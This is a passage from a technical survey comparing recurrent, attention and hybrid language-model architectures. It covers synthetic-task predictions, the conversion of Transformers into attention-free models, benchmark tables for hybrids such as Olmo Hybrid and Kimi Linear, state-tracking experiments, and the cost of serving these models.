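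| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba-2 | Differences within the noise | Held up to 8 billion parameters |
| A smaller output gate improves gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet | Not visible | Held in tests at 1 to 3 billion parameters, without published scores |
| Attention-free models have poor recall | Visible at 500 tokens or fewer | Held up to 8 billion parameters |
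| Attention-free models learn multi-step lookup more slowly | All models close to guessing | Still impossible to test reliably |

The tasks have a good record of prediction, especially for Canon layers and recall, and they take little compute. One run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 40,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. But Allen-Zhu invented the tasks, designed the Canon layers and ran the large experiments. Other tasks might have led to different predictions, and independent researchers haven't tested whether these tasks can predict the ranking of architectures that Allen-Zhu didn't study.

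The first version of the artificial-task study, from May 2025, included no experiments with Gated DeltaNet. The current version includes them, but it also mentions early results from the larger models, so a reader can't confirm that the prediction about Gated DeltaNet came before the result.

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, tested small models on a set of artificial tasks. Larger versions of the architectures with higher average scores also had lower perplexity on the Pile. This is independent evidence that artificial tasks can predict loss, but it doesn't show that they predict recall in large models, because two models with almost the same perplexity can differ greatly in recall.

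*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), the newest set of tasks, compared 24 architectures on 16 artificial tasks, using models with only 150,000 to 200,000 parameters. Attention did best on recall, and some models with the delta rule came close. Most recurrent models that only apply a decay, a group that includes Mamba-2 and gated linear attention, did worse. But the delta rule gave no consistent advantage in recall in Allen-Zhu's much larger models, which is one reason for caution about the *Tasklets* results.

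The two studies may disagree because Zuhri and colleagues deliberately made the recurrent states smaller than the sequences, so their models had to use memory efficiently, whereas Allen-Zhu's models had far more memory than the birth-year test required. Zuhri and colleagues also tried only three learning rates, each ten times the last, so they could easily have missed the narrow range that Okpekpe and Orvieto found for Mamba. Zuhri and colleagues haven't tested whether their rankings hold in larger models.

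The results also show that rankings depend strongly on the choice of tasks. LSTMs and similar older networks did badly on recall but were the best at keeping a running total modulo 10 and tracking a series of rearrangements. Attention and the newer recurrent models scored close to zero on those two tasks.

### What a small study should check

A study should first estimate how small a difference it can detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, detecting a true difference of 1 point 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 16 runs of each architecture. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes about two runs of each. By Allen-Zhu's figures, 32 runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each would take roughly 22,000 GPU-hours, about half as many as one 8-billion-parameter run on a trillion tokens. Heineman and colleagues found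 that averaging scores over the last few checkpoints consistently improved predictions.

The Transformer's score on each test should be well above guessing and well below 100%. Each architecture needs its own search for a learning rate, and if the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the search should cover a wider range. The models should train on sequences of equal length and have similar access to neighbouring tokens. Otherwise, the results can show which complete design does better, but not whether the memory update caused the difference.

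Researchers should measure recall as well as average loss, using a test that gives the model several similar facts, then unrelated text, then a question about the facts. They should also train recurrent models and Transformers at three or more sizes under the same conditions and report how the gap between them changes. If they plan a larger run, they can first publish a prediction for it with a margin of error. A small study that does all this can still miss a weakness in a skill that none of its models has begun to learn.

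## Removing attention from trained models, and adding some back

Researchers can turn a trained Transformer into a recurrent model by replacing its attention layers and retraining it briefly. These converted models keep most of the Transformer's scores on multiple-choice tests but score much lower on mathematics, programming and recall. Hybrid models trained from scratch have done better, beating Transformers on most tests in three large comparisons. Several of the largest open models now use mostly recurrent layers with some global attention.

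### How conversion works

Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Qwen2.5 Transformers with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters into attention-free models with RWKV layers. They began by copying the attention layers' query, key, value and output matrices into the matching parts of the new layers, with the query matrix becoming RWKV's receptance matrix. The feed-forward layers stayed in place. Training then had three steps:

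1. Each recurrent layer received the same input as the attention layer it would replace and learned to reproduce that layer's output. This took 100 million tokens, after which the researchers removed the attention layers.
2. The whole model learned to match the original Transformer's probabilities for the next token, using another 250 to 700 million tokens.
3. The model trained on ordinary next-token prediction for 100 million tokens, in sequences of 16,384.

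The second step minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities $q$ are from the Transformer's probabilities $p$:

$$\sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the Transformer gives two possible words 70% and 30% and the new model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.08. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. At each position, the new model learns from the Transformer's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas ordinary text provides only the token that came next.

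The third step was necessary because the first two used sequences of only 512 tokens and produced models that made poor use of context. Goldstein and colleagues later found that they could mostly skip the third step by using sequences of 4,096 tokens in the second.

The conversion used less than 0.005% as many tokens as the original training and cost less than $2,000 for the 72-billion-parameter model. It is cheap because the new model keeps nearly all of the original's knowledge. When the researchers started the attention-related matrices from random values instead of copying them, the results were worse but still reasonable. They take this as a sign that factual knowledge is stored mainly in the feed-forward layers.

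### What converted models keep and lose

The table compares each Qwen2.5 chat model with its converted version. The 7-billion-parameter conversion uses a variant of RWKV-7, and the two larger ones use a variant of RWKV-6.

| Test | Qwen 7B | Converted 7B | Qwen 32B | Converted 32B | Qwen 72B | Converted 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.7 | 68.2 | 81.8 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 77.5 |
| LAMBADA | 69.6 | 68.4 | 75.2 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
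| HellaSwag | 80.5 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 83.0 | 87.4 | 85.7 |
| PIQA | 79.4 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.0 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 60.9 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| WinoGrande | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 76.3 | 79.6 |

The losses are largest on MMLU, where they rise from 3.5 points to 5.9 as the models get larger. The rise is probably due to the change of design rather than to size, because a 7-billion-parameter conversion with the RWKV-6 variant lost 6.0 points. The choice of memory update also made a large difference. Plain linear attention, whose memory never fades, scored only 54.9 on MMLU at the smallest size.

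Scores fall much more on tasks that require the model to write a long answer or search a long prompt. Goldstein and colleagues ran the tests below on RWKV-7 conversions of Qwen2.5-7B, except for the last two rows, which are for conversions of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Original | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 85.9 | 61.4 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 79.9 | 50.0 |
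| RULER at 16,384 tokens | 69.7 | 16.5 |
| Minerva Math, answers up to 1,024 tokens | 41.4 | 25.9 |
| Minerva Math, answers up to 2,048 tokens | 59.9 | 27.6 |

Allowing longer answers to mathematics problems raised the original model's score by 18.5 points and the converted model's by only 1.7. A model that reasons in writing has to refer back to its earlier steps, and the researchers suggest the converted model may do this badly.

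They also used the same procedure to convert Qwen3-8B-Base to Softpick, a variant of attention that can still look up every earlier token, which is in effect a control experiment. The converted model scored 85.7 on GSM8K, compared with 86.1 for the original, and 81.7 on HumanEval, compared with 80.5. The retraining therefore seems to do little harm, and most of the damage probably comes from replacing attention with recurrence. The control is imperfect because Softpick is also much closer to the original attention than recurrence is, and so easier to fit.

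This damage may not show up in the loss. In *Attention to Mamba* (2026), Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple converted the Transformer Pythia-1B into an attention-free model with Mamba-like layers. They first trained a linear form of attention to approximate the original, then used it to initialise the new model. The final model had a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for Pythia, a difference in loss of only about 0.01. It still trailed Pythia on some tests that depend on recall from the prompt.

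### A short window does as well without any training

A simpler way to limit a Transformer's memory is to let each token attend only to recent ones. This fails badly because Transformers learn to put a lot of weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Attention weights must sum to one, and these "attention sinks" absorb weight that an attention head doesn't need elsewhere. Letting each token also attend to the first four tokens avoids the failure.

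*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Transformers with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, without further training. Each token could attend only to the first 4 tokens and the latest 60. The models kept 93.2% of their MMLU scores and 99.0% of their average on six standard tests. Models converted to RWKV-6 kept 92.4% and 99.1%, respectively.

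The MMLU comparison is slightly unfair to the conversions. Their scores are identical to the zero-shot results in *RADLADS*, while the windowed models had five solved examples in the prompt. Compared with the original models under the same conditions, both methods keep about 95% of the score at 7 billion parameters. At 72 billion, the windowed model keeps 97% and the RWKV-6 conversion 93%. The windowed models have the best average in 9 of 11 cases, but one of these wins is doubtful because the windowed model's scores match the original's exactly on all six tests.

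If an untrained model with a 64-token window can keep 99% of its average score, that average is very little evidence of whether a new memory works. Von Oswald and colleagues' tests with restricted attention suggested the same. Tasks that require writing an answer are harder. With the same 64-token window, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model's score on GSM8K fell from 75.6 to 0. The next table shows the results with a 512-token window.

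| Test | Full attention | 512-token window | RWKV-7 conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval | 64.0 | 39.6 | 45.1 |
| RULER | 98.6 | 22.7 | 10.9 |
| BabiLong, 8,000 tokens | 62.2 | 43.6 | 48.4 |

The two limited models use similar amounts of memory. In this version of Qwen, the window stores 2 × 512 × 4 × 128 = 524,288 numbers per layer, and an RWKV state with 28 heads of 128 channels stores 28 × 128 × 128 = 458,752. The window model scores higher on GSM8K and RULER, while the RWKV conversion scores higher on HumanEval and BabiLong. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that, for every original model they tried, the 512-token window had the best average on generation and on long texts, although it did not lead on every test.

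A model with an attention window can still do well on recall tests without remembering much. In a 4,096-token prompt, a 512-token window will contain a randomly placed needle 12.5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B with this window found the needle 19% to 23% of the time, while the original model was almost perfect. The method beats two linear-attention conversions on these tests, but its own recall is still poor.

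### Why conversion doesn't test training from scratch

The original Transformer learned the facts behind a converted model's high MMLU score by training on trillions of tokens with attention in place. Conversion only has to preserve those facts, so the score isn't evidence that a recurrent model could have learned them. The 72-billion-parameter conversion therefore doesn't show that attention-free training works at that size.

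Its failures don't show the opposite either, because less than a billion tokens gives a recurrent model little chance to learn what to keep. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that their training is too short for the new model to make good use of mechanisms the Transformer lacked. If slow learning causes most recall failures, as Allen-Zhu argues, a recurrent model trained on trillions of tokens might recall much more than a converted one.

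### NVIDIA's hybrid and Olmo Hybrid

NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter hybrid, with attention in only 4 of its 56 layers, scored 53.6 on five-shot MMLU. Trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, the Transformer scored 50.1 and pure Mamba-2 scored 48.7. The hybrid's lead over the Transformer is about four times the standard deviation for such a difference, as estimated from Madaan and colleagues' repeated runs. Waleffe and colleagues found the hybrid ahead of the Transformer on all 12 of their standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

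Olmo Hybrid provides a similar comparison at 7 billion parameters and about 6 trillion training tokens. Its baseline, Olmo 3, uses local attention in three quarters of its layers and global attention in the rest. Merrill and colleagues replaced the local layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and kept the global ones, so the experiment compares recurrence only with local attention.

The hybrid reached Olmo 3's final MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer. The table shows scores after the main training run and after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. The Olmo 3 developers had not used the last four tests while designing their model.

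| Test | Olmo 3, main run | Hybrid, main run | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| Questions with written answers | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
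| BIG-Bench Hard | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DM Math (short calculations) | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

After the main run, the hybrid is ahead of Olmo 3 on five of the nine and behind on both programming tests, DM Math and questions with written answers. After mid-training, it leads on code and written answers and ties on the other two. The architecture's effect is less clear after mid-training than after the main run, because for mid-training Merrill and colleagues gave the hybrid the data mixture from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs.

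The hybrid's advantage on long texts also depends partly on training choices. After both models were trained on longer sequences, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, 14.1 points higher than Olmo 3. But the hybrid had dropped its explicit position encoding before this stage, while Olmo 3 had kept its own. When both used Olmo 3's method, the lead was 6.0 points. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid trailed by 3.0 points.

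### Kimi Linear and its baseline

Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 48 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through a few of many alternative feed-forward networks. Its recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, gives Gated DeltaNet a separate decay for each key channel. If $\tilde{S}_t$ is the memory after this decay, the layer computes

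$$\tilde{S}_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t), \qquad S_t = \tilde{S}_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - \tilde{S}_t k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The layer can therefore keep some channels and clear others, as gated linear attention does, while still correcting individual associations.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared its model, also called Kimi Linear, with one that uses global attention in every layer and was trained with an identical recipe. Both models' attention layers use multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, Kimi Linear scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro and the all-attention model scored 47.2. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Kimi Linear scored 84.3 and the all-attention model scored 81.3.

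A third model, a hybrid with ordinary Gated DeltaNet layers, scored 47.9 on MMLU-Pro. Mixing recurrence with attention therefore added less than a point, and most of Kimi Linear's lead on this test comes from its new recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides some independent support for the new layer. In its experiments on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised MMLU-Pro scores by 5 points.

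The Kimi researchers also varied the share of attention in smaller models with the same training computation:

| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (all attention) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

One attention layer in four gives the lowest perplexity, but its lead over one in two is negligible, so the main reason to prefer fewer attention layers is efficiency. With one in sixteen, the model does worse than the all-attention version. The developers kept some global attention because retrieval from long texts remains the main bottleneck for purely linear models, according to *Kimi Linear*.

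### Tracking a changing state

A hybrid can outperform both pure attention and pure recurrent models if each kind of layer handles something the other does badly. Attention retrieves stored details, while some recurrent layers are better at state tracking, or following something through a series of changes. In a shell game, for example, a ball starts under one of five cups and the dealer swaps the cups many times, so the ball's final position depends on every swap and their order. A recurrent model can update its record after each swap. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compose arbitrarily many swaps in one pass, though it can get around this by writing out the intermediate positions.

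Merrill and colleagues tested these abilities with small models and short programs. In the state-tracking task, a program gives five variables the values 0 to 4 and swaps those values over many lines, and the model must give one variable's final value. In the recall task, the program lists many bits, and the model must give the one at a given position. A third task combines the two. Its variables hold positions in the list, so the model must follow the swaps to find the right position and then look up the bit.

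| Task | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | Falls quickly with more exchanges | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Recall | Nearly perfect | 83% with 64 bits, 68% with 128 | Perfect |
| Both combined | Gets worse with length | Gets worse with length | Nearly perfect |

Guessing would score 20% on the first task and 50% on the others. Merrill and colleagues also proved that a hybrid can solve the combined task with a single switch between layer types, in either order. Under the same conjecture, neither a Transformer nor a recurrent model can solve it for programs of every length.

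The recurrent layers in these models use a slightly modified Gated DeltaNet. The standard update can at most erase everything stored under a key, because the factor $\beta_t$ is between 0 and 1. Merrill and colleagues let the erasing factor go up to 2, so the update can also reverse the sign of the stored value. The matrix that multiplies the old memory can then have a negative eigenvalue.

Suppose the memory holds the values of two variables as (3, 8), nothing decays, and the key is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. With a factor of 2, the update multiplies the memory by

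$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is (8, 3), an exact swap. With a factor of 1, the result is (5.5, 5.5), and the model can no longer distinguish the two original values.

Without this ability, and with 128 exchanges, pure Gated DeltaNet fell to 22% on state tracking, close to chance, and the hybrid fell to 36%. The hybrid also dropped to 57% on the combined task, but its recall stayed perfect.

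These results show how a hybrid can be more capable than either kind of layer alone, but they may not explain why hybrids score higher on ordinary benchmarks. Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do well without negative eigenvalues, and NVIDIA's hybrid does well with Mamba-2, which can't perform such swaps at all. In the Olmo scaling experiments, a Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues improved with size about as well as one with them. Recurrent layers may help for more ordinary reasons, such as giving the model information about token order and distance. Kimi Linear relies on them for this, and its attention layers have no position encoding.

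### What developers had chosen by late 2026

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with up to 397 billion parameters, follows the same three-to-one pattern as Olmo Hybrid, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

Moonshot went much further with Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear and counts 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of global attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69 recurrent layers but reduces the computation in the other 24. For each query, these layers attend only to up to 2,048 earlier tokens, chosen by a learned component. In a text of a million tokens, that is about one token in 500.

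NVIDIA has also stayed with hybrids. The largest of its 2025 Nemotron-H models had 56 billion parameters and used attention in 10 of its 118 layers. The later Nemotron 3 family still combines Mamba-2 with attention. NVIDIA presented Nemotron-H mainly as a way to reduce the cost of running a model at a given level of accuracy.

MiniMax, by contrast, returned to full attention in October 2025 for its M2 model. Its first large hybrid, described in *MiniMax-01*, had 456 billion parameters and mixed linear attention with occasional layers of ordinary attention. The company said the hybrid had looked as good as a Transformer on standard benchmarks but showed clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. MiniMax also found that the software for serving linear attention was immature. For example, storing the recurrent state at low precision caused problems, and standard methods for reusing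 earlier computation didn't work well.

MiniMax's experience may be consistent with Moonshot's, since their designs differ. MiniMax used ordinary attention in one layer out of eight and a linear attention without the delta rule, while Kimi K3 uses ordinary attention in about one layer out of four and has a more selective memory. Neither company has published a matched Transformer at the size of its largest hybrid, so it is hard to tell whether these differences explain the results.

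### Quality and cost

Developers can choose a hybrid because it performs better or because it is cheaper to run, and the evidence for these two reasons differs. The best evidence on quality comes from the matched comparisons, which go up to 8 billion parameters for ordinary models and 48 billion for a mixture of experts. Kimi (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses training computation about 2.5 times more efficiently than its predecessor, K2, but K3 also has several other architectural changes and better data and training methods, so the figure doesn't show how much the recurrent layers contributed.

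The gains in memory use and speed are clearer. With attention in only a quarter of the layers, the KV cache shrinks by up to 75%. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi Linear generated up to six times as much text per second as its all-attention baseline in contexts of a million tokens. These gains matter most for agents that read and write very long texts.

Recurrence can also make it harder to reuse earlier processing. Many requests to a coding assistant start with the same text, so servers store the results of processing it and reuse them. A KV cache can be cut back to the point where two requests diverge, but a recurrent state can't, so the server needs a copy saved at or before that point. Kimi had to develop new software for this. At K3's launch, the company charged $0.30 per million tokens for reused input and $3.00 for new input, and it says that more than 90% of input in coding work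 is reused. Without this software, much of the cost advantage could disappear.

None of these developers has removed global attention entirely from its large models. No published attention-free language model trained from scratch appears to have more than about 15 billion parameters. RWKV-4 has 14 billion and the largest RWKV-7 has 13.3 billion, while the 72-billion-parameter RWKV model was converted from a trained Transformer. Developers have good reasons not to pay for a larger one, since using only a few attention layers fixes most known recall failures and still removes most of the cache. Their choices therefore show that hybrids are the safer investment, but are only weak evidence about how well a much larger attention-free model would perform.
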